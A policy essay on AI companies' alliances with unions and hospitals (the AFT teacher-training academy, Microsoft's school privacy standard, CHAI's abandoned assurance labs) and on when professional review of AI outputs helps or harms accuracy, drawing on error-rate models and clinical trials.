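AI companies have openly allied with unions or hospitals in three cases, whereas pilots and aircraft manufacturers argued about crew size before technical bodies that neither side ran. The union federation AFL-CIO signed a partnership with Microsoft in 2023. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 for a training academy. Hospitals and technology companies built the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which planned a national network of laboratories to test medical software. None of these alliances seems to have changed a statute or regulation, though the AFT has won binding contract terms from two of the companies.

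Such alliances could give rule-makers better information than either side would supply alone. But a profession that comes to depend on a company's money could ask for less, and the alliance could produce standards that developers outside it cannot easily meet.

### Microsoft and the AFL-CIO

Microsoft (2023) promised AI courses for union leaders and workers, and "labor summits" where they could tell its developers what they thought of the technology. Microsoft and the AFL-CIO agreed to propose and support policies together. Under a neutrality framework, Microsoft also agreed not to campaign against employees who wanted to join an AFL-CIO union.

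The neutrality clause was the most valuable one for the unions. The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, called it perhaps the broadest pledge of its kind by a major American company and thought the partnership could help Microsoft avoid labor trouble as it expanded in AI. An organizer for the Animation Guild expected the clause to help the union grow, according to People's World's *Early victory on the AI front*. Hundreds of video game workers at Microsoft's Activision joined the Communications Workers of America in 2024, but an earlier agreement already covered them, so their success is little evidence of the newer clause's effect.

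The policy clause committed the partners to support apprenticeships and funding for career and technical education, which few unions or employers oppose. It did not mention layoffs or limits on how employers use AI. The partners do not seem to have gotten any bill or regulation adopted together. The summits were designed to inform Microsoft's developers, not legislators. Campus Labor's *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a post on a blog for union members, found no public account of what happened at the summits or who paid for them.

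The AFL-CIO does not appear to have softened its demands. Its technology institute helped produce the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI. The federation also testified for Colorado's truck driver mandate in 2026, but that is weaker evidence because Microsoft had little at stake in the mandate.

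### $23 million for teacher training

Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, first met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to discuss a partnership in 2023. She later approached OpenAI so the training would not be tied to one company's tools. In July 2025 they announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, based at the Manhattan headquarters of the United Federation of Teachers, the AFT's New York City affiliate. It aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, which works out at less than $60 per teacher.

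According to *Big Tech training teachers to prepare classrooms for AI revolution*, an Associated Press story in The Independent, Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, took a $325,000 grant from Microsoft to develop online courses.

In return, the companies get a "wealth of information" about adapting their products to classrooms, according to Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). They also get future customers, since a teacher who learns to plan lessons with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, may well ask the school district to buy it. Microsoft's grant is about 0.3 percent of a $4 billion program that includes giving its AI tools to schools.

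The union controls the content. Teachers design and lead the sessions, which must include tools from several companies, and the union owns the materials. A workshop in San Antonio used Google's Gemini, although Google did not fund the academy. At a New York session in March 2026, about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents, and one science teacher wanted to use them to find gaps in his lessons (Education Week (2026)). In May, Weingarten said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum. She negotiated the deal and has reason to defend it, but she was criticizing the companies in other respects at the time. Even if the companies don't influence the curriculum, they benefit from a course that teaches people to use their kind of product.

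### Members object to the money

In September 2025, union bodies representing teachers in Los Angeles and San Francisco passed resolutions against taking AI companies' money. CFT, the AFT's California affiliate, followed in October. Its resolution called the funding a "massive conflict of interest" that undermines members who want to keep untested AI tools out of classrooms or stop schools from replacing teachers' aides with them (CFT, 2025). CFT also barred its officers and staff from accepting pay from education technology companies or taking part in events those companies sponsor.

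Members also complained of secrecy. The union had not published its contracts with the companies when Campus Labor compiled its account in August 2025. Delegates to the union's 2024 convention had voted to "proactively engage with" technology developers, but their resolution did not mention Microsoft's money. The executive council endorsed the academy in AFT's *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction* on July 22, 2025, two weeks after the union announced it. Council members may have discussed it earlier, but their minutes are not public.

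Weingarten defends the arrangement by saying that schools lack the money and nobody else offered to help. This explains why she went to the companies, but it also shows why members worry, since a union with no other source of funds cannot easily refuse their money.

### The union asks for more restrictions

AI companies' funding has not stopped the American Federation of Teachers from seeking restrictions on AI. In May 2026, Weingarten called for bans on AI that elementary pupils use directly, such as digital tutors, and on companion chatbots for students under 16, as well as a tax on large technology companies (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). Her plan also asked the federal government to develop teacher training and safety research independently of AI developers, an awkward request given that they fund the union's academy. Delegates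 adopted the plan's main steps in July (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*).

The union might have gone further without the money, for instance by opposing AI use by older students, which the plan would allow under a teacher's supervision. But the union could afford to lose the $23 million, which over five years comes to about $2.50 a year for each of its 1.8 million members.

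Some school districts, including Los Angeles, have adopted similar limits, and in September 2026 New York City suspended student use of AI for a year in elementary, middle and most high schools. The union sought these changes against its funders' commercial interests, so they are hardly the alliance's work.

### Contract terms in place of a law

The alliance has a better claim to the "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard", which the two unions and Microsoft announced on September 9, 2026. The 30-page agreement is between Microsoft and the academy, according to Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*. Its main terms are fairly strict:

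- Microsoft may not train AI models on student or teacher data, apart from specific safety-related data.
- Independent groups must test the security of its systems.
- It must report data breaches within 72 hours.
- It may not offer students chatbots that simulate human relationships.

The standard has a gap because Microsoft may "improve products" with data about how people use its tools once it has removed names and other identifiers, and AI can sometimes identify people from such data by combining clues. Sparks describes how a pupil's essay about a family vacation in Maine and a teacher's request for a letter about a divorce might together identify the child.

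These contract terms bind Microsoft only after a district adds them to its agreement (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* says any US district can do so from November 1, 2026, without renegotiating. If Microsoft then breaks the terms, the district can end the agreement or seek damages. Families presumably have to rely on the district to act, and a small district may not have a lawyer who can tell whether Microsoft has complied.

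On November 9 the unions announced a binding agreement with Anthropic too. According to AFT (2026), the agreement would make safety, privacy and transparency standards enforceable in thousands of schools. OpenAI was still negotiating in September. Weingarten had complained in May that the companies were slow to accept the academy's standards because doing so would require product changes, so the concessions were probably substantive. The academy gave her a reason to keep meeting the companies, but the threat of classroom bans may have influenced them just as much.

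Children's advocates at Fairplay praised the unions but said Congress and the states should have acted first, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026). Private standards could weaken the case for a law, because companies can tell legislators the problem is solved. Weingarten says the union will keep pressing for laws.

She also wants the terms to become an industry standard, which could put small developers at a disadvantage. If independent security tests cost a company $50,000 a year, the expense would be negligible for Microsoft, but a startup with 20 school districts as customers would have to charge each of them another $2,500 to cover it. That may be a fair price for protecting children's data. There is no evidence yet that the terms have driven any developers out of the market.

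### CHAI's plan to test medical AI

The charge that large companies were using standards against small ones did far more damage to CHAI. Brian Anderson, a physician who now runs the coalition, helped found it while at MITRE, a nonprofit that advises government agencies. Accounts date its founding to 2021 or 2022, and it became a separate nonprofit in March 2024. Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and other founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Unlike the American Medical Association's framework with the Digital Medicine Society, CHAI included vendors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, sat on the board.

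In December 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" in the medical journal JAMA. The labs would test developers' software before hospitals bought it, ideally on patient records the developers had never seen. CHAI expected about 30 labs and planned to publish the results as report cards, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. A hospital could then look up how well a program had worked on patients like its own, without running a trial.

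The plan would have been a form of system oversight, and federal officials liked it. Two senior officials from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), one of them from the FDA, joined CHAI's board as non-voting members. They left in July 2024, a month after Republican lawmakers had warned the FDA against "outsourcing" its role to CHAI. In January 2025 HHS cited the JAMA proposal in its strategic plan for AI and said it might consider rules to support such testing. No rule followed, but this is the clearest sign that any of these alliances informed rule-makers.

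### Who would judge whose software

Startups objected early, as did the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in them. a16z argued that representatives of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic dominated CHAI's leadership, and that the labs would let these companies control who could enter the market. If hospitals bought only software that had passed the labs' tests, a startup competing with Microsoft would have needed a good grade from a system Microsoft had helped design. Mayo Clinic Platform (2024) itself said that labs run by large AI developers would not be ideal, for ethical reasons.

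Anderson answered that smaller firms should join if they wanted a say in the standards. He told Reader (2024) that the coalition would fail if only universities and large technology companies led it. The article also reports that CHAI would charge dues on a sliding scale. Lower dues would help startups that cannot afford to join, but the critics objected to having to join at all. At a CHAI meeting in October 2024, members were still debating who should pay for the tests. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that one doctor suggested buyers and developers split the cost.

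CHAI gave up on the network in early 2025. Anderson said hospitals were more interested in monitoring software they had already installed. One of the country's richest hospitals told him that it already spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. CHAI did not announce the change until June, when Anderson described it as a matter of "naming conventions".

One surviving project shows how a lab might have worked. Two medical schools, Icahn and Morehouse, supply patient records with identities removed, and the company BeeKeeper AI runs different vendors' heart failure software on them in a secure system. The other companies that CHAI recommended mostly help hospitals keep track of AI they already use. Some startups pay CHAI a share of their revenue instead of a membership fee, which gives it a financial interest in companies it recommends. In February 2026, CHAI told its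 recommended partners to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI.

In October 2025, HHS Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused the coalition of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. O'Neill also called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join in order to compete, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition. The officials were warning of a possible harm, since the national network never opened and so could not have shut out any startup. When the network collapsed, startups also lost a cheap way to show hospitals that their products worked.

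CHAI now presents itself mainly as a voice for hospitals and clinics, and Anderson denies that it is a gatekeeper. Its partnership with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, could matter more than the labs, because if the commission made CHAI's practices a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have to follow them without any new law. In July 2026 CHAI started a program to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI (PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026)). In August it formed a group to write guides on defending against cyberattacks that use the most advanced models (Hughes's *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (2026)).

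Little evidence suggests that working with vendors has softened what doctors ask of them. The American Medical Association made its toughest demands on developers' liability in 2026, and hospitals still want developers to monitor their own products.

In December 2026 CHAI's CEO, Anderson, argued that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, and that state sandboxes could help supply that proof (Hughes 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). CHAI's member hospitals could help Utah's pilots find injuries that Doctronic may never hear about, because they treat the injured patients. With a patient's permission, they could check who renewed the prescription.

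## What a professional's approval is worth when the AI is more accurate

The hospitals in CHAI wanted to monitor software they had already installed, which is a form of system oversight. The American Medical Association and the first stages of Utah's pilots rely on case review, in which a person checks individual outputs, usually before they take effect. Case review protects patients and clients as long as the reviewer catches the machine's mistakes. But once the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer can also add mistakes by overruling correct answers.

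### One case or the whole system

Case review and system oversight catch different failures. The Epic Sepsis Model was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had independently tested it. A later test on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Doctors had been responding to those alerts, but each doctor saw one patient at a time, and the patients the model missed triggered no alert.

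System oversight has the opposite weakness, since an audit that finds a dangerous refill in March does not help the patient who took it in February. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a person: approving each decision ("in the loop"), watching and stepping in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"), or setting goals and reviewing overall results ("over the loop"). Approving each decision gives the most control, but people with heavy workloads end up rubber-stamping. People who watch become less alert over time, and reviewing overall results reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three and keeping approval of each decision for cases where the stakes are high or the person affected is vulnerable.

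### A simple model of case review

Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer fixes a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct answers. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

The first term counts the AI's errors that the reviewer missed, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer added.

Suppose a reviewer fixes half of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of its correct answers. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer fixes 50 of them and introduces 45 new errors among the other 900. That leaves 95 errors, or 9.5 percent, hardly better than the 10 percent without review. If the AI gets only 20 wrong, the reviewer fixes 10 and introduces 49, which leaves 59 errors, or 5.9 percent, nearly three times as many as without review.

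Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which is the same as

e > w / (c + w).

This reviewer breaks even when the AI's error rate is 9.1 percent. Catching every error would lower that point only to 4.8 percent, while spoiling one correct answer in 1,000 instead of one in 20 would lower it to 0.2 percent. When the AI is very accurate, a reviewer's most useful skill is therefore recognizing which answers not to change.

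Some models of human review leave out cases where the reviewer changes a correct AI answer to a wrong one. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so review never makes the output worse. That assumption is reasonable for someone who changes a label only after finding a definite mistake, but less so for a doctor who has their own opinion about the diagnosis.

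A reviewer probably also catches a smaller share of errors as the machine improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. Careful checking may not be worth the time either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking a draft takes nine lookups of three minutes each and an error that slips through loses ten hours. Checking everything takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5 percent. When an AI model reviewed drafts with those times, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near the break-even point. The test doesn't directly show how people behave, but a busy professional faces the same tradeoff.

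An employer could pay reviewers to stay alert. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed rises sharply as the AI gets better, and that some firms would rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged (Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of getting any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, because a reviewer who hands in the AI's answers untouched already earns nearly the full amount.

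### Where the model misleads

The model weights all errors equally. Suppose instead that the AI's errors are 100 times as harmful as the reviewer's, because the AI occasionally misses a fatal drug interaction while the reviewer's mistakes lead to unnecessary blood tests. The break-even point then falls from 9.1 percent to about 0.1 percent, and review is worthwhile even for a very accurate AI. This is the best argument for case review, but it holds only if the reviewer can catch the AI's most harmful errors.

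Many of the worst errors are hard to see. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. To catch them, a doctor reading the AI's plan would have to notice what was missing.

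The reviewer and the AI may also miss the same cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an old and a new version of a program that scores mammograms for cancer risk. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which turn up after a screening that found nothing, the figure stayed at about 45 percent. The improvement was entirely in cancers that radiologists were already finding. This does not prove that radiologists and the program miss the same cancers, because some interval cancers were probably invisible or did not yet exist at screening.

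Review works better when the person sees only doubtful cases. Suppose the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and flags 100 cases as uncertain, including 15 of the errors. The error rate among flagged cases is 15 percent, above the break-even point. If the same reviewer checks only these cases, they fix seven or eight errors and change about four correct answers to wrong ones. The total falls from 20 errors to about 17, compared with 59 if the reviewer checks everything.

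When professionals review only the cases the AI flags, nobody looks at the five errors it missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for SNAP, the American food aid program. If the AI flags 60 percent of the errors it can detect, reviewing only flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to the payment error target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brings 25 to the target. Although these results are simulated, they support checking some unflagged cases.

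### Professionals with AI against AI alone

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments on whether people and AI do better together, most of which used older kinds of AI. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second result rests on much less evidence, because only 171 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents chose the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers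 at each step. Still, the pattern matches the 2024 results, which came from almost entirely different studies.

Medical trials show the same gap. A 2024 trial gave 50 physicians written cases to solve with or without GPT-4, and access to the model made no clear difference. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult cases with images and test results. One group worked alone, while the other wrote down a diagnosis and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. The paper also cites a trial by Everett and colleagues that tried two ways of combining doctors with AI. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), 81 orthopedic physicians assessed 307 patients without AI and again with it a month later.

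| Trial | Professionals alone | Professionals with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (2026) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 (2026) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Orthopedic diagnosis (2026) | 52.5–60.9% | 65.0–68.0% | 76.4% |

The kidney trial's figures imply that clinicians rejected at least 38 percent of GPT-5's correct diagnoses. In 178 answers, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The clinician switched to the right diagnosis in 85 of these and kept the wrong one in 93. Clinicians were right at first in only 69 answers, so GPT-5 was right in at most 178 + 69 = 247, and 93 is 38 percent of 247. At that rejection rate (*w*), even a reviewer who caught every AI error would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 27 percent of the time, and GPT-5 was wrong in about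 23 percent of cases.

The participants were making their own diagnoses, though, and did not know that GPT-5 was the better diagnostician. A doctor whose job is to approve or reject an AI's answer may overrule it less often. The result still shows that professionals don't automatically adopt a correct answer when they see one. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong also corrected it only 35 to 47 percent of the time after seeing the AI's advice.

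Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for specialist-level cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but many AI systems scored higher without a doctor. Some physicians never used the AI, and those who did exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. Many left out good recommendations it gave them. If they had added all of these to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than those of either the physicians or the AI, so the physicians knew things the AI had missed.

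All of these trials used written or prepared cases, which set out the relevant facts clearly. A real patient may forget a symptom, and someone has to decide which questions to ask. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models in which the models beat human professionals in only 33 percent of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. Many of those studies tested models that are now old, but the results are still a reason to measure accuracy on the actual job before deciding that the AI is better.

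### Where people plus AI did better

The strongest evidence for combining radiologists with AI comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI software scored each scan for risk, sent the highest-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them.

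The AI-supported readers detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent in the standard arm, and both arms correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. Interval cancers were slightly less common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. The trial did not measure deaths, and because a radiologist read every scan, it could not show whether one was needed. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models screening by AI alone and finds that it would miss the fewest cancers but raise many more false alarms, so AI-assisted reading looked like better value.

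In law, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a similar gain. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, and a reviewer then has to check that the other side's documents prove its claim. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without one and took 24 to 34 percent less time. The assistant cited the passages it relied on, so reviewers could look them up.

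Checking is also valuable when the machine makes many mistakes. The review *For the record*, which covers software that writes medical notes, reports that human editing cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent, a reduction of about 88 percent.

A smaller study suggests that people can improve the results of even a very accurate system. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, the AI identified a brain abnormality correctly in 97 percent of cases and senior clinicians in 96.8 percent, while the two together reached 98.1 percent. A formula averaged the AI's probability with the clinician's confidence, so neither could overrule the other. But the comparison used 100 cases, so a one-point gain is about one patient.

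Sánchez suggests that results differ so much because some AI outputs are easier to check than others. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, and a court reviewer can check a citation by reading the page, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly the same reasoning as making one. Although this explanation is untested, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis of AI in policing, makes the related argument that to find an error in a general-purpose AI's analysis, the reviewer must already know the right answer or work it out independently, which takes up the time the AI was supposed to save.

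### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias lowers *c*, because people accept errors they would not have made alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for the others. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. The course was not enough to prevent automation bias, but the trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

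Earlier experiments found larger effects. In a 2023 study that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice that they believed came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent for very experienced readers and from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent for inexperienced ones. In another experiment, ten British screening readers found 71 percent of a set of cancers without AI but only 39 percent when the software had failed to mark them. The researchers included far more AI errors in these tests than working systems make, so the figures overstate how often reviewers are misled in practice. They may not overstate how often a reviewer accepts an error when one occurs, because someone who sees only one error a month has even less reason to be suspicious.

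Other evidence points the other way. In the kidney trial, clinicians changed only one of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one after seeing a bad suggestion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot prepared assessments for specialists. Doctors who received the assessments wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not, so they do not seem to have copied the assessments. They may also have ignored good advice, which would look the same in the notes.

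The kidney specialists wrote down their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. That probably protected them from its errors, but it may also have made them reluctant to accept its correct answers. A reviewer who trusts the AI more will spoil fewer correct answers and catch fewer wrong ones, so a general instruction to be more or less skeptical moves *c* and *w* in the same direction. Review improves only if the reviewer gets better at telling good advice from bad. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did not manage this. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

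In a Swedish mammography study called ScreenTrustCAD, the software read each scan separately and the radiologists did not see its result. Any scan that the software or a radiologist flagged as suspicious went to a joint discussion. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, using the software as a third reader in this way worked better than two radiologists alone. Independent readings take more of the radiologists' time, but they keep the software's mistakes from influencing the first human opinion.

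### Losing the skill to check

Deskilling would lower *c* over years rather than in a single case. The main evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centers that began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancer. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Nineteen experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

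The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the drop, and that the journal has published a correction.

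Even if the AI did cause the drop, patients may have gained overall. In an earlier randomized trial, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4 percent to 54.8 percent. One expert told the Science Media Centre that some people would say "who cares" if doctors using AI find more cancer, while others would worry about an AI making the same mistake on a massive scale without proper supervision. The lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable and when the endoscopist is supposed to catch what the AI misses. A rule that relies on professional approval depends on the endoscopist's ability to catch those misses.

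Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, has a formula for how much hands-on work keeps that skill from declining. Suppose a professional works through a share *h* of cases by hand and approves the AI's output in the rest. Skill grows through work on cases where the AI fails, at a rate φπ, where π is the AI's failure rate. It decays at a rate γ when the professional only approves. Growth and decay balance when hφπ = (1 − h)γ, so the minimum share is

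h = γ / (φπ + γ).

For radiology, Bauer calculates that radiologists would keep 92 percent of the work if the AI failed in 10 percent of cases. If it failed in 2 percent, with the same rates of learning and forgetting, they would keep about 98 percent, leaving the AI hardly any work to take over.

The formula is too strict in assuming that professionals learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist can also learn from ordinary cases with known outcomes, and airline pilots practice engine failures in simulators. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a person who watches a nearly perfect machine gets little practice at correcting it, and more of that practice has to be artificial as the machine improves.

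### What approval does besides catching errors

A professional's signature also identifies someone who must answer for a decision. Sánchez cites an article by the ethicist Daniel Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting the software's advice with reasons beyond the fact that the software gave it. That is good advice when the doctor can evaluate the answer. Otherwise, the patient can learn from the signature whom to sue but not why the decision was made. IDx showed that a company can take on the financial responsibility, though it can't lose a medical license.

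An ordinary user's approval of an AI's actions is worth even less than a professional's. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for telling users of an AI agent that "you're always in control" on the grounds that the agent asks permission before important actions. A user who lacks the time or knowledge to judge the request may click yes, and then appear responsible for the result.

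Consent requires more than an accurate diagnosis. A patient choosing between surgery and watchful waiting for a slow cancer has to weigh a longer life against side effects, and no test score settles that choice. A doctor can explain the options, notice hesitation and ask about it, and the patient can refuse. The doctor doesn't have to recheck the diagnosis to have this conversation, so a law could guarantee the conversation and leave the diagnosis to software.

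The power to refuse may be the most valuable part of a professional's approval, and it would remain valuable even if the AI never made a mistake. An accurate program still does what its owner configures it to do, so if a hospital set its software to discharge patients a day early to save money, the software would do it. A doctor who has to sign each discharge can refuse, and so can an auditor whose client wants to hide a loss. The protection is limited, because the doctor often works for the same hospital. But it is harder for an owner to do something plainly wrong when hundreds of people have to cooperate than when the owner only has to change one setting.

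Some professions might still sign off on work but no longer serve these functions. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had 31 experts and several AI models rate how risky it would be to automate various work tasks. On the tasks where the AI models disagreed most, legal, personnel and management experts gave higher risk ratings than the models did. Gao and Huang expect wages to depend increasingly on a worker's ability to take on risk, and call this a "compliance premium". A client who pays that premium gets someone to blame and perhaps an insurance policy, but gets a careful check only if the professional spends time on one.

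### Proposals to change what a license certifies

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, asks what a professional credential is for when software can easily produce judgments that look competent. Someone still needs a license to prescribe drugs or sign off on a bridge, but the content of the work increasingly comes from software. Lovén outlines several replacements, including credentials for a specific way of working with AI, audits of that process, and strict liability for whoever signs.

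A credential for a workflow would resemble a pilot's type rating, the extra qualification needed to fly a particular kind of airliner. A radiologist might qualify to read mammograms with one program under one procedure. This fits the evidence better than a general license, because the trial results depended heavily on how people and software shared the work, and MASAI in effect tested a workflow. But AI models change far more often than airliners. Nobody would seek a credential that every update voided, while one that survived every update would soon describe a system that no longer exists. A standard set of test cases, kept secret from the vendor and rerun after each update, would solve much of this problem. The tests would occasionally have to include the reviewers too, because a better model can make them less careful.

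Under strict liability, a signer pays for harm even if no one proves carelessness. In the model, a strictly liable signer, unlike a doctor under ordinary malpractice law, would pay for every final error, whether it came from the AI or from the review. The signer would therefore have a reason to stop overruling a machine that is usually right. But the signer would also pay for defects that no reviewer could find. A doctor who signs 5,000 AI diagnoses a year with a 2 percent error rate would be liable for up to 100 errors and could do little about most of them. This is the American Medical Association's best reason for making vendors pay.

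According to Bauer, liability can also show clients which professionals have kept their skills, because a professional who can still catch the AI's errors will lose less money by promising to pay for them. When clients can rarely prove fault, the promised payment must exceed the actual loss to make up for the cases that go unproved, but American courts often refuse to enforce agreed damages that large. Bauer calculates that such promises generally don't work in contracts between American businesses. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that regulators should test fallback skill directly instead of waiting for clients to learn it from the market.

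Sánchez proposes such a test, with audits of how clinicians perform without AI. The test should use real patients only when necessary. If AI raises adenoma detection by 14 points, as it did in the randomized trial, then for every 100 patients a doctor examines without AI for practice, about 14 would leave with an adenoma that AI would have helped find. Recorded cases and simulators avoid this. How much fallback skill society needs also depends on the job. A clinic can usually postpone scans for a week if its screening software fails, but a pilot whose automation fails in flight still has to land the plane.

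The last proposal is to loosen case review as the AI passes tests, as in Nolla's staged pilot. Most pilots test the AI by counting how often the doctor agrees with it, which works while the doctor is clearly the better judge. But if a doctor is right in 90 percent of cases, an AI that never made a mistake would agree with the doctor only 90 percent of the time and fail a standard of 95 percent agreement, while an AI that copied the doctor's mistakes would pass. Once the two are close in accuracy, the test needs another way to settle their disagreements, such as a panel of specialists who don't know which answer came from the AI, or the patient's health six months later.

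A regulator could also measure *c* and *w* by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue, some with a planted error and some without. If reviewers catch few of the planted errors and overrule many correct answers, removing the reviewers would lower the error rate, and the money spent on them could pay for audits. If they catch most of the dangerous errors and rarely overrule correct answers, the rule should stay. The planted errors would also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare.

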